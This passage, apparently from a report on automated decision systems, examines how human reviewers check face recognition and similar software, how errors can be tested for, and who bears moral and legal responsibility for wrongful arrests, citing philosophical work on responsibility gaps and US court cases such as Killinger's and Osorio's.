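| Time per case | Time stamps, with longer reviews of difficult cases | Hundreds of approvals a few seconds apart |
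| Authority | Cases in which a reviewer's rejection ended the matter | Only rejections need a manager's consent |
| Freedom from penalty | Appraisals that treat wrong approvals as seriously as wrong rejections | Staff who overrule the software miss their targets |
| Logged reasons | Reasons for approvals and rejections, written before anyone acts | The same sentence in every file |

The legal tests are weakest on independent evidence. California's privacy rules mention other relevant information, but a reviewer could satisfy the ICO's list by studying only the data the software used. In a face match, independent evidence might be phone records or an alibi. In recruitment, the reviewer could read the CV and write down her own view before she sees the score. This would keep the score from influencing her first impression, though it would not give her new facts. It also takes longer, and an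 employer that bought the software to avoid reading CVs may see little reason to do it.

Reviewers may have the authority to overrule a system but still be penalized for using it. The Polish advisers had formal authority, but some of their managers took it away in practice. An auditor should read the reviewers' performance targets as well as their job descriptions, and ask what happened to the last few people who overruled the system. If nobody can name anyone who did, the software may be very good, or staff may have learned that overruling it is unwise.

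### Ninety-six seconds per alert

Suppose one reviewer receives 300 alerts in an eight-hour shift. She has an average of 96 seconds for each, or 84 if she takes an hour of breaks. If she also spends 30 seconds recording her reasons, she has 54 seconds left to examine the alert.

Fifty-four seconds may be enough to compare two photographs. The passport staff in White and colleagues' experiment had only 18 seconds to compare one face with eight others. But 54 seconds is not enough to telephone a witness, request travel records or read a long file. If a proper check takes five minutes, 300 alerts need 25 hours of work, more than three reviewers can do in a shift even without breaks. A manager who assigns one person to the job has decided that most alerts will not get a proper check, whatever the written procedure requires.

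The reviewer could divide her time unevenly. If she spends 30 seconds on each of 240 alerts that look simple, she uses two hours and has six minutes for each of the other 60. This is probably better than spending 96 seconds on every alert. However, a false match with a close lookalike will look simple, so it may end up among the 240. An auditor who checks only the 96-second average would miss this, and should also check how long the reviewer spent on the alerts that later proved wrong.

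### Why a 98% approval rate proves little

Managers can easily calculate how often reviewers approve the software's outputs. A very high rate can mean that reviewers approve without checking, or that they check carefully and find the software is usually right. Regulators sometimes treat routine agreement as a sign that nobody is checking.

| | Good system, careful reviewer | Poor system, passive reviewer |
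|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 200 |
| Outputs the reviewer rejects | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs among those rejected | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 0 | 196 |
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |

The passive reviewer rejects 20 outputs more or less at random, perhaps to look conscientious, and four of them happen to be wrong. Her manager would see the same rejection rate as the careful reviewer's manager.

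An organisation can distinguish a careful reviewer from a passive one by adding 50 outputs it knows to be wrong to the normal queue, without telling the reviewer which they are. The careful reviewer might reject 47 of them, while the passive one, who rejects 2% of everything, would reject about one. Fifty cases are enough to show that difference but too few to measure a detection rate precisely, since a result of 47 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 84% to 98%. At 96 seconds each, the 50 cases would take the reviewer 80 minutes.

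Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, and the airport records whether the screener notices. If police plant past false matches, they should choose close lookalikes, because almost anyone can reject a randomly chosen stranger. Someone must also remove the planted matches from the queue before an officer acts on them. The organisation also needs to plant outputs it knows to be right, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

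The test may overstate how well reviewers catch errors in normal work. If one alert in 200 is normally false and the planted cases raise that to one in 20, reviewers will meet errors more often and may watch for them more closely. The organisation could keep the planted cases rare by spreading them over several months, but it would then wait longer for a result. Managers should also be cautious about punishing individuals for missed errors, since a reviewer who fears for her job may reject correct outputs to be safe.

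Planted errors work best when somebody knows the right answer. An agency cannot easily plant a false prediction that a visitor will overstay, because it has no certain answer to compare with the reviewer's. An employer has a similar difficulty with applicants, but it could take the old applications of employees who have since done very well, remove their names and place them near the bottom of the software's ranking. If the recruiter never picks them out, the employer will know that her review does not find good applicants whom the software ranks too low.

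## Who is to blame when many people each did a small part?

If a police force never tests its reviewers, a wrongful arrest may be the first sign of how much they miss. Everyone involved can then blame somebody else. An anonymous tipster, a bank investigator, several detectives and a court official helped to put Kimberlee Williams in jail, and none of them could have done it alone. Philosophers disagree about how to divide the blame in such cases, and some think that when the software involved can learn, there may be nobody to blame.

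### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Two common answers are to blame whoever is in charge and to blame the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each government official helped to cause the harm and whether she acted willingly.

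*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) explains that these questions identify more people than one might expect if the investigator describes the harm precisely. After a huge oil spill, nobody may have caused all the damage to the coast, but somebody skipped a safety precaution when drilling the well. Similarly, no single detective in Maryland caused Williams's six months in jail, but particular detectives failed to ask how the bank had identified her. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse for managers than it seems. A police chief cannot foresee that a certain detective will skip a certain check, but he should know that busy detectives often skip checks, and plan for it.

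Part of the puzzle is what counts as a cause. For example, three officers might review a match under a rule that the force makes an arrest if at least two accept it. All three accept a false match. The arrest would still have gone ahead if any one of them had rejected it. So if a cause is something without which the harm would not have happened, none of them caused it. Some legal philosophers ask instead whether an act was a necessary part of a group of acts that was enough to produce the harm. Any two acceptances were enough, and both were needed in each pair, so by this test all three officers helped to cause the arrest. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) argues more generally that theorists have been too quick to conclude that nobody is individually responsible for what a group did.

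Even so, the individual faults may not account for all of the harm, which Thompson points out can be far greater than those faults put together. Not following up an email and not making a few phone calls are ordinary failings at work, but in Maryland they contributed to a woman losing six months of her life.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named "many hands" as one of four barriers to holding people accountable when computers are involved. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applied all four to software that learns from data.

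| Barrier | What it obscures | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Who caused the harm | One company trains a face recognition model, another builds it into a product, and a police force sets the threshold |
| "Bugs" | Whether anyone was at fault | A supplier says that every large program has errors, so nobody is to blame for this one |
| The computer as scapegoat | Who could have acted differently | An official tells an applicant that "the system" refused her |
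| Ownership without liability | Who is liable, and for what | A licence reserves all rights for the supplier and disclaims all damage |

Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helped to cause the death, but it had no intentions. The mistake is more tempting with software that appears to recognise faces or judge applicants, because people used to do that work and answer for it.

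Machine learning has also changed the excuse of blaming bugs. Programmers can often find and fix a coding error, but a statistical system will make some mistakes even when it works as designed. Cooper and colleagues imagine software that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. If it misses a patient's tumour, the company can say the product performed as promised. If she objects that an average does not excuse the mistake in her case, the company can call the mistake a bug, and it can keep switching between the two answers. Cooper and colleagues reply that a margin of error results from human decisions, which presumably include the decision to sell the product at that accuracy.

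They also describe the opposite tactic, in which a company blames the user. The supplier of a confusing product can say that the customer misused it, as Tesla has done after accidents involving its Autopilot driving software. A force or employer that buys such a product can in turn blame the employee who used it.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Thompson and Nissenbaum thought that the people at fault were hard to find. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that in some cases they do not exist. His main argument has two premises and a conclusion:

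1. It is fair to blame someone for what a machine does only if she could foresee and control it well enough.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator can sufficiently foresee or control what a machine will do if it keeps learning while in use.
3. Therefore nobody deserves blame for some of the things such machines do.

Matthias explains that the instructions for an ordinary product transfer control from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes. Learning machines upset this division. Matthias describes a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have known what the lift would learn in that building, and the building's owner did not program it.

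Two further claims are meant to show that the gap is unavoidable. People often cannot supervise the machine, because it works too fast or has information they lack. And modern societies will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

According to The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said nearly twenty years later that closing the gap would mean tackling companies such as Google and Apple. That sounds more like a complaint about powerful people who escape blame than one about machines nobody can control.

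### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that Matthias considered only one kind of responsibility. They distinguish four gaps:

- A culpability gap arises when nobody deserves blame for a harm.
- A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their own actions to one another, such as a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
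- A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency, perhaps because a private company made the software.
- An active responsibility gap arises when the people who design or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm.

A case can involve one of these gaps without the others. If an officer refuses a visa because of a warning that neither he nor the applicant understands, there is a public accountability gap even if the refusal was correct. An employer that has never considered whether its ranking software overlooks good applicants has an active responsibility gap before anyone complains.

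Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that learning software is not the only cause, since large bureaucracies produced culpability gaps long before it existed. They think such gaps matter because people who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. They therefore criticise both "fatalists", including Matthias, who treat the problem as new and intractable, and "deflationists", who dismiss it. They doubt that a new liability law or a clearer explanation on the screen would close all four gaps. Instead, they propose designing the software and the organisation around it together, so that both respond to the right human reasons and suit what people can do.

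### The case against a gap

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards responsibility as a flexible set of practices that can adapt to new technology. People can demand answers, criticise conduct and insist on changes even when nobody foresaw a particular harm. His argument is persuasive about accountability, because a police force can explain why it bought a system regardless of what the system later did. It may not answer Matthias, who asked whether anyone deserves blame.

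In 2022, Peter Königs challenged people who worry about responsibility gaps to specify when they occur and explain why they would be bad. Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, such as when an operator on Earth loses a remotely controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars. Society then bears the loss. If a fund promptly compensated everyone harmed by learning software, it is not obvious what further purpose blame would serve. *Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) questions whether "responsibility" is a useful term for analysing these cases, because it obscures moral differences that more precise words would reveal.

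One answer to Königs is the view, defended in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision, even if experts agree that the machine decided correctly. On this view, jailing someone without anyone taking responsibility is itself an injustice, and a payment afterwards does not remove it. This seems right for arrests, though it gives less reason to worry about the executive in the lift.

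### Does a face search leave a gap?

Matthias's second premise does not fit a police face search very well. Britain's National Physical Laboratory could test a particular version of the algorithm behind the Police National Database, presumably because that version does not change as officers use it. Police therefore had evidence about the software's errors when they chose the threshold.

Knowing the software's error rate is often enough for police to be blamed, even if they don't know which results are wrong. Matthias uses lifts to argue that a known rate does not settle who is responsible, because even if 97% of them work almost perfectly, that is no guarantee against errors. But a restaurant owner who knows that one in a hundred of his oysters is bad could not excuse himself by saying that he cannot predict which customer will fall ill.

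The same reasoning applies to the invented example of 1,000 searches. At the low threshold, 500 searches returned only innocent people, compared with 60 at the higher one. A chief constable who chooses the low threshold cannot know which additional searches will produce only false leads, but he can foresee that there will be roughly 440 of them. He can also decide what officers must do before they act on a lead. He therefore has enough foresight and control to answer for the policy, though not for every arrest as if he had ordered it himself.

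The closest example in Matthias's article is a system that looks for lung cancer cells. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss cancer, which meant more false alarms. Matthias concludes that the programmer did the best he could and does not deserve blame for a false alarm if the system's limits are known. That may well be right, but it doesn't show that the programmer lacked control, because he chose to accept more false alarms and can defend that choice. Similarly, if the threshold for a face search was unreasonable, the people who chose it are to blame. If it was reasonable, an innocent suspect may have suffered a harm for which nobody is to blame, but that is because nobody acted badly.

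Matthias's argument would fit border software better if the software rewrote its own risk rules after each batch of refusals. The Court of Justice has ruled out criteria that change without human involvement for air passengers in the EU. The judges had other reasons for this, but it also means officials cannot plausibly say that the rules developed without them.

Matthias also rejects human review as a solution, because the cancer system was meant for places with no pathologist. If an expert were always available, he says, nobody would need the machine. Police forces do have people to check a match, and those reviewers are the obvious people to blame when a false match gets through.

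### The moral crumple zone

The human operator closest to an automated system may receive more blame than they deserve. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the passengers, and in Elish's comparison, blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

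One of her main cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot switched itself off over the Atlantic at night. The pilots had to fly by hand and did not understand what was happening. One of them kept pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming them alone ignores the role of automation. Because of it, they had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and then they had to take control in an emergency.

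A police reviewer can be in a similar position. If she has to clear 300 alerts in a shift and accepts a false match, investigators will easily find her name in the log. They will have to look beyond the log to identify the manager who decided that one person could do the work, and whoever bought the software without testing how well people could check its results.

An article on the AI website AIhub criticises Elish's idea for covering only what happens after a failure. The workers who are blamed for failures also prevent most of them, and the software gets the credit. If an EU passenger unit receives 600 hits and its staff reject 500, a minister may announce that the software identified 100 suspicious travellers. The staff's corrections would make the software look more reliable than it is, but they would still take the blame for any mistake they missed.

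But the idea can become an excuse. The pilots of Flight 447 had only minutes to understand a confusing emergency, while the detectives in the Williams case had more than a year. A detective may have no control over the face recognition software, but he decides whether to apply for a warrant. Robert Dillon alleges that police in Florida knew their suspect was a regular customer at a restaurant five hours' drive from Dillon's home. If that is true, a poor algorithm would not excuse the officers who pursued Dillon anyway.

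Blaming the officer also does not have to reduce the blame on anyone else. A detective can be fully to blame for ignoring an alibi, and his chief can be fully to blame for having no rule that required him to check it. Compensation is different because it is a fixed sum that several parties can divide, so one party pays less when another pays more.

### When is a reviewer negligent?

Many harder cases fall between the overloaded reviewer and the officer who ignores an alibi. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, Philosophy & Technology, 2026) divides automation bias into two types. In weak automation bias, a reviewer follows the software's output, or takes the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, without looking at accessible evidence to the contrary. In strong automation bias, the reviewer considers the contrary evidence and follows the software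 anyway.

They regard weak bias in high-stakes work as negligence, because the reviewer intends no harm but fails to take the care her job demands. They see strong bias as a different failing, epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of its source.

Much depends on what counts as "accessible" evidence. For Jovchevski and colleagues, evidence is accessible if someone with the expertise the job requires, making a proper effort, could recognise that it contradicts the output. A document in a database does not count if finding it would take an unreasonable amount of time. They also exclude errors caused by an impossible workload. They distinguish automation bias from institutional pressure, citing a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted the accuracy of risk assessment tools but used them because doing so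 made their decisions professionally safer.

| What the reviewer did | Likely judgement |
|---|---|
| Had 20 seconds and no way to open the file | Not negligent; the fault lies with whoever set the workload |
| Had time to read the alibi in the file but never opened it | Negligent (weak automation bias) |
| Read the alibi and assumed that the software must be right | Potentially more than negligent (strong automation bias) |
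| Thought the software was wrong but feared the penalty for overruling it | Partly to blame, along with whoever set the penalty, but not biased |

Jovchevski and colleagues find strong bias especially troubling for two reasons. It can undermine the reviewer's autonomy, because she may act against her own judgement or stop seeing herself as entitled to decide. It also defeats the purpose of having her there. A person whose liberty is at stake is owed reasons that concern his own case. If the reviewer can say only that the software is usually right, she has given a reason to trust the software but has not explained why she disregarded the evidence about him. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that an error made this way can be morally worse than the same error by a system that officially decides alone.

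The software's record is evidence too. In 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police had 2,067 true alerts and ten false ones, so the odds that an alert is right are about 207 to 1. Suppose an officer notices a difference between the two faces that is ten times as common in false matches as in true ones. The odds fall to about 21 to 1, so the alert is still about 95% likely to be right. In the earlier example of retrospective searches, where the top candidate was the culprit half the time, the same difference would lower that probability to about 9%. An officer who noticed the difference could therefore reasonably follow the alert, but a detective who noticed it and still followed the search result would be reasoning badly.

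Changing one's mind to match the software is not always a mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which pathologists replaced their own estimates with the software's 67 times, and 29 of those changes made the result more accurate. They accept that following reliable software can be rational, and that a reviewer may follow it after thinking the case through, but they object to letting its reputation settle the matter. This objection is convincing for an arrest, but a strong record may be reason enough to ask someone his name in a brief conversation in the street.

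Strong bias is also unlikely to be more blameworthy than weak bias in every case. Lawyers usually treat recklessness as worse than negligence because a reckless person sees a serious risk and takes it. A reviewer who reads a man's alibi and sincerely believes that the software has disproved it may not see much risk, and she has at least opened the file, unlike a colleague who did not bother to. She is clearly more than negligent if she suspects that he is innocent and continues anyway, or if she hides the alibi from the court, but her fault then has little to do with automation.

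### Dividing responsibility without a single culprit

Organisations can decide in advance who will answer for what, without waiting to find someone to blame. There are several principles for doing so.

The most familiar approach is to assign duties by role. A proposal in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology would require the developer of a system to show that it is technically robust, and the deployer to make sure that people and software work together effectively. Both would have to monitor the system in use and report failures. Developers and deployers would then know their duties before anything goes wrong. But an employer could appoint a junior "AI oversight officer" who has no power to switch anything off, and who would take the blame for failures they could not prevent. Thompson notes a related problem, that people who knew about a defect often had no power to fix it, while those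 with the power often did not know about it.

Responsibility could instead fall on whoever has the power to prevent the harm. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for those best placed to prevent certain harms, which means they would have to pay even without proof of fault. In an invented example, a police force receives 1,000 face matches a year, which lead to four wrongful arrests, each doing £60,000 of harm. Checking phone records for every match would cost £50,000 and prevent three of the arrests, avoiding £180,000 of harm, so the force should do it. The software provider could halve the number of wrongful arrests by spending £1 million on better software. This would avoid only £120,000 of harm a year at one force, but £6 million if 50 such forces use the software. So more than one party may be responsible, and whether the provider is one of them can depend on how many customers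 it has.

The main weakness of blaming people according to their power to prevent harm is that it can reward them for staying powerless. A provider that monitors how customers use its software can prevent more harm than one that doesn't, so it would bear more of the blame. Unless the law also requires monitoring, the provider's lawyers may advise against it.

A third principle is that whoever benefits from a system should be liable for its mistakes. Many people would find this fair, especially when a supplier earns large profits while its contract disclaims all liability. The principle is less helpful when the benefits are widely spread. If a face search catches a burglar, the people he would have burgled next benefit most, and nobody knows who they are. A supplier paid a fixed fee earns the same whether a police force uses its software carefully or carelessly, so its earnings are a poor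 guide to what it did wrong.

Finally, the organisation could be held responsible as a whole. Thompson acknowledges the claims that this avoids blaming individuals unfairly and that the organisation is best able to pay compensation and make reforms. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes a form of shared responsibility for medical software that nobody can fully explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* raises the central difficulty of how to blame a group for what a few members did without being unjust to the rest. For example, a fine on a police force may mean fewer officers on patrol, and so burden people who never used the software. Thompson adds that if only the organisation is responsible, either all its members are equally to blame or all are excused, whatever each one did.

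Thompson's example is the official commission on the September 2001 terrorist attacks, which chose not to blame individuals. The commission wrote that "information was not shared" without identifying who should have shared it. He thinks this made its report less useful, even for readers who did not want to punish anyone, because they could not tell which jobs needed to change.

Thompson would combine individual and collective responsibility. Independent investigators would first separate personal mistakes from defects in how the organisation works. The organisation would then appoint named people to watch for those defects and correct them or recommend corrections. If the organisation failed again, everyone would know whom to ask, even if many people had contributed. Thompson admits the irony of adding more people to solve the problem of many hands. He insists that the overseers need independence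 and information, because otherwise they would only be the next people to take the blame.

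## Who has been made to answer, and on what legal grounds?

Thompson wanted investigators to examine everyone's part in a failure, but a court usually examines much less, because the injured person has to choose whom to sue and on what legal ground. In the United States, people who sue over a wrongful arrest mostly rely on section 1983, an 1871 federal statute. It lets them claim compensation from anyone who violated their constitutional rights while acting for a state or local government. They can sue police officers under it fairly easily, cities with more difficulty, and software companies hardly ever. The choice of defendant mattered a great deal in the case of Jason Killinger, whom an officer in Reno, Nevada, arrested after a casino's system misidentified him.

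### A "100% match" at the Peppermill casino

Killinger, a long-haul driver for UPS, went to the Peppermill casino during a break on 17 September 2023. Its software matched him with a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Security guards stopped him and called the police, who sent Officer Richard Jager. Killinger says he offered Jager several identity documents, a UPS pay stub and a vehicle registration in his own name.

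Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino* quotes Jager's body camera recording. In it, Jager remarks that the software "says it's a 100% match" and argues that a reasonable person would see one man with two names. Killinger says Jager accused him of getting a fake licence from a friend at the state's motor vehicle department.

The 100% was a similarity score, not the probability that Killinger was the banned man. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* describes later testimony in which the casino's security director said around 10% of such alerts were wrong, while a former guard said it was closer to 50%. The guard said he received up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100%, some for people who looked nothing like the person on the list.

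Even the director's figure gives weak support for the arrest. Suppose that nine alerts in ten are right, that one banned person in 100 would carry convincing papers in another name, and that everyone else carries their own. Once Killinger had shown his papers, the probability that he was the banned man would fall from 90% to about 8%. With the guard's figure, it would fall from 50% to about 1%. Jager also thought the faces looked alike, but the software had picked out Killinger because of that resemblance.

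Jager phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could establish his identity. The police therefore used the arrest to find out whether they had grounds for it. The fingerprints cleared Killinger. The local news site This Is Reno (2026) reported that he spent about four hours in detention, while Our Town Reno reported half a day.

The arrest then went to the city prosecutor's office, where a lawyer could not confirm the match and asked a detective, Monique Sheahan, to look into it. She watched a recording of the banned man receiving his notice to stay away and saw that he was not the person arrested. She also found no evidence of a conspiracy with the motor vehicle department. According to court records, she was then ordered not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful. If that is right, her review left no report for other officers to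 learn from.

### Why the officer won on the arrest claim

Killinger first sued the Peppermill casino, which settled for an undisclosed sum. The Constitution mainly restricts governments, so a business usually answers under ordinary state law, though there are exceptions. The Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, considered whether another Nevada casino had violated a customer's constitutional rights by detaining him for trespass. The judges noted that staff had told the customer to leave, which was sufficient warning under Nevada's trespass law. In Killinger's case, the suspicion of trespass depended entirely on his being the man the Peppermill had warned.

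He then sued Jager for arresting him without probable cause, the reasonable grounds that the Fourth Amendment requires. Courts have not set a percentage for this standard, and an officer can have probable cause and still arrest the wrong person. In *Hill v. California* (1971), police who had grounds to arrest a man named Hill mistook another man in his flat for him and arrested that man instead. The Supreme Court held that the arrest was lawful because the mistake was reasonable.

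Jager took full responsibility for his mistake at a sworn interview in January 2026 and said a face match required corroboration, which he did not have, according to the amended complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. He had no training on face recognition before the arrest, but he has since attended a session and said he would not make the same decision again.

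In March 2026 Judge Miranda Du granted Jager qualified immunity on the arrest claim. This court-created doctrine protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. The facts of an earlier case need not be identical, but the law must have been clear enough that any reasonable officer would have known his conduct was unlawful. The test concerns what a reasonable officer could have believed in 2023, so Jager's later regret did not settle the question. His sergeant's instruction probably made the mistake seem more reasonable.

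Judges may also grant immunity without deciding whether the officer broke the law. A Nevada woman arrested for attempted child endangerment argued that officers had misunderstood what the crime of attempt requires. The Ninth Circuit (2023) declined to decide whether they had, because a reasonable officer could have thought there was probable cause.

The case for immunity is that an officer who has to act within minutes should not be held liable for failing to predict how judges will treat a new technology. The case against it is that judges can grant immunity without deciding the underlying legal question, which leaves the law unclear and lets the next officer claim immunity too. This problem is worse for software than for most police work because the police may have switched products by the time a court rules.

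Jager has not escaped the lawsuit altogether. Killinger is still pursuing him for excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabrication of evidence.

### Why the city may still have to pay

In the same ruling, Judge Du let Killinger add the City of Reno as a defendant. In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the Supreme Court held that cities can be sued under section 1983 only when their own policy or custom caused the violation. An officer's violation alone is not enough, whereas a delivery company normally has to pay if its driver carelessly hits someone. But cities have no qualified immunity, so a court can find that an arrest was unconstitutional, excuse the officer because the law was unclear, and still order the city to pay.

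Reno had no policy on face recognition. Jager testified that the force customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification, and he says he had made perhaps hundreds of such arrests. Court filings by the city's lawyers suggest officers considered the casino's software "so reliable" that they asked the Peppermill to help identify suspects.

That evidence helps Jager and hurts the city, because if everyone in the force accepted these matches, a new officer could more reasonably believe he was allowed to do the same, and it is easier to show that the force had a custom. Together, the two rules tend to move liability from the officer to the organisation that taught him the habit, which seems fair here. They work less well when an officer makes an unusual mistake where the law is unclear, since he may be immune and the city may have no custom to answer for.

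Killinger's lawyers also argue that the city failed to train its officers. The Supreme Court has made such claims difficult, because the city must have been deliberately indifferent to an obvious need for training, and claimants usually have to show a pattern of similar violations. The lawsuit alleges that Reno's officers made thousands of unlawful arrests based on face matches, but most of those matches may have been correct, and nobody seems to have counted the wrong ones. The dispute over the casino's error rate matters more for this claim than it did for the arrest itself. Out of 1,000 alerts, the director's figure implies about 100 false ones and the guard's about 500. The force could hardly have failed to notice 500 false alerts if its officers acted on them.

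*Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) reports that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, filed a brief supporting Killinger in September 2026. They argue that nothing corroborated the match and that the lack of training makes the city liable. Biometric Update agrees that a score cannot stand alone as evidence, but disputes their claim that different algorithms may produce "very different measures of similarity", saying this is mainly true of less accurate algorithms.

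Killinger's lawyers have asked Judge Du to hold the city liable for the arrest without a jury trial. Press reports in mid-October covered the motion but mentioned no ruling. The lawyers have also hired a policing expert, who argues that the arrest would have broken Nevada law even if Killinger had been the banned man. The expert may be right, but that would not settle the constitutional claim, because in *Virginia v. Moore* (2008) the Supreme Court held that an arrest with probable cause can satisfy the Fourth Amendment even if state law forbids it.

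### A detective who did not get immunity

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky took a stricter view of a detective. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, from the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial, describes the lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran the man's picture through face recognition software, which returned a police photograph of Osorio and a Facebook profile in another name. Kilmer concluded, for reasons not recorded, that both belonged to Osorio.

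He wrote in the sworn complaint that he had found the photograph using "investigative tools" and that it matched the video, but he did not mention face recognition. Police in Florida arrested Osorio in January 2025, and he spent 15 days in custody before getting bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges that May, after Osorio showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man was at the bank.

Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the claim against Kilmer or to grant qualified immunity at this stage. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling does not establish that Kilmer did wrong, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case this early has to assume that the claimant's version of events is true. Kilmer can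 appeal against the denial of immunity before any trial.

Kilmer had weeks to check the match, while Jager had to decide during a stop. Kilmer's force also had a written policy that a face match could not establish probable cause without further investigation. Breaching a force's policy does not by itself defeat immunity, but the officer will find it harder to argue that his mistake was reasonable. The breach also makes the city harder to sue, because the officer acted against its policy. A written policy can therefore shift liability back to the individual officer, which is fair only if the force trains officers to follow the policy and checks that they do.

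### When one official relies on another

Jager at least saw the man he was arresting and the evidence against him, but an arresting officer often has only a message from a colleague. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the arrest is lawful if the officer who sent the message had probable cause, even if the arresting officer knows none of the evidence. But in *Whiteley v. Warden* (1971), police arrested a man after hearing a radio bulletin based on a warrant that had too little evidence behind it. The Supreme Court held that passing the message on could not make the arrest lawful.

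The officer who relied on the bulletin will usually still have immunity from damages, because trusting a colleague is reasonable. An injured person therefore has to find whoever introduced the error. In Kimberlee Williams's case, that would have meant suing the detectives who applied for charges rather than the guards at Fort Sill. She probably could not have used Section 1983 against the bank's investigator or the anonymous CrimeDex user, who were involved earlier, because both were apparently private individuals.

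Two Supreme Court cases concern errors in the records themselves. In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), Phoenix police stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way down a one-way street, and their computer showed a warrant for his arrest. A court had cancelled it 17 days earlier, but a clerk had apparently failed to report this. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), an Alabama investigator asked a neighbouring county whether Bennie Dean Herring was wanted. The county's computer listed a warrant, and the investigator arrested Herring before a clerk discovered that the warrant had been withdrawn five months earlier.

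Police found drugs in both cases, and a gun in Herring's. Both men asked the courts to exclude the evidence and lost. The judges reasoned that exclusion is meant to deter police misconduct and would do little to prevent isolated clerical mistakes. In *Herring*, they said evidence could still be excluded if the errors were reckless or systemic. In *Evans*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that police could not reasonably rely on a record system that had no way to check its accuracy and routinely led to false arrests. Her description would fit a face recognition system that was wrong half the time, if officers arrested people on its alerts alone.

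These rulings concern the exclusion of evidence, which helps only people on whom the police found something. They do not decide who should compensate an innocent person. *Baker v. McCollan* (1979) is more relevant to that question. Linnie McCollan's brother had posed as Linnie when he was arrested on drug charges, so the resulting warrant named the wrong man. A Texas sheriff held McCollan over a New Year weekend before anyone compared him with the photograph on file. The Supreme Court rejected his constitutional claim, but suggested that it might view a much longer detention despite repeated protests differently. By that standard, Killinger's few hours in detention would be hard to challenge if his arrest had been lawful, but Kimberlee Williams's six months would not be.

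In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), the Ninth Circuit was less forgiving of an error nobody had checked. A number plate camera on a police car misread one digit of Denise Green's plate, and the software flagged her car as stolen. The officers in the car could not read the plate in the blurred picture. They radioed the misread number to a dispatcher, who confirmed that it belonged to a stolen grey truck, but Green was driving a dark red Lexus. A sergeant who heard the messages followed her without reading the whole plate, because he assumed the other officers had confirmed it. Police stopped her at gunpoint and handcuffed her.

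The dispatcher had correctly confirmed that a vehicle with the plate number he was given had been stolen, but not that the number was on Green's car. The sergeant could have read her plate while he was behind her at a red light. The appeal judges held that a jury could find the stop unreasonable and refused to give the sergeant immunity at that stage. The city later settled for $495,000.

*Green* may be less help to Killinger, even though Reno is also in the Ninth Circuit, because an officer can more easily claim that a mistake about a face was reasonable. Anyone can see that a 3 is not a 7, or that a Lexus is not a truck, but two people can sincerely disagree about whether two similar faces match.

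### How Porcha Woodruff lost

Porcha Woodruff sued over her arrest in Detroit, which at least six people had approved. *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Levy, 2025), the federal judge's decision in her case, identifies them. In January 2023, Laurence Walker told police that he had met a woman and that her associate had then robbed him of his car. A face search returned 73 candidates. An investigator chose Woodruff, an analyst reviewed his choice, and a manager confirmed it. Walker then picked a photograph of her, taken eight years earlier, from a line-up.

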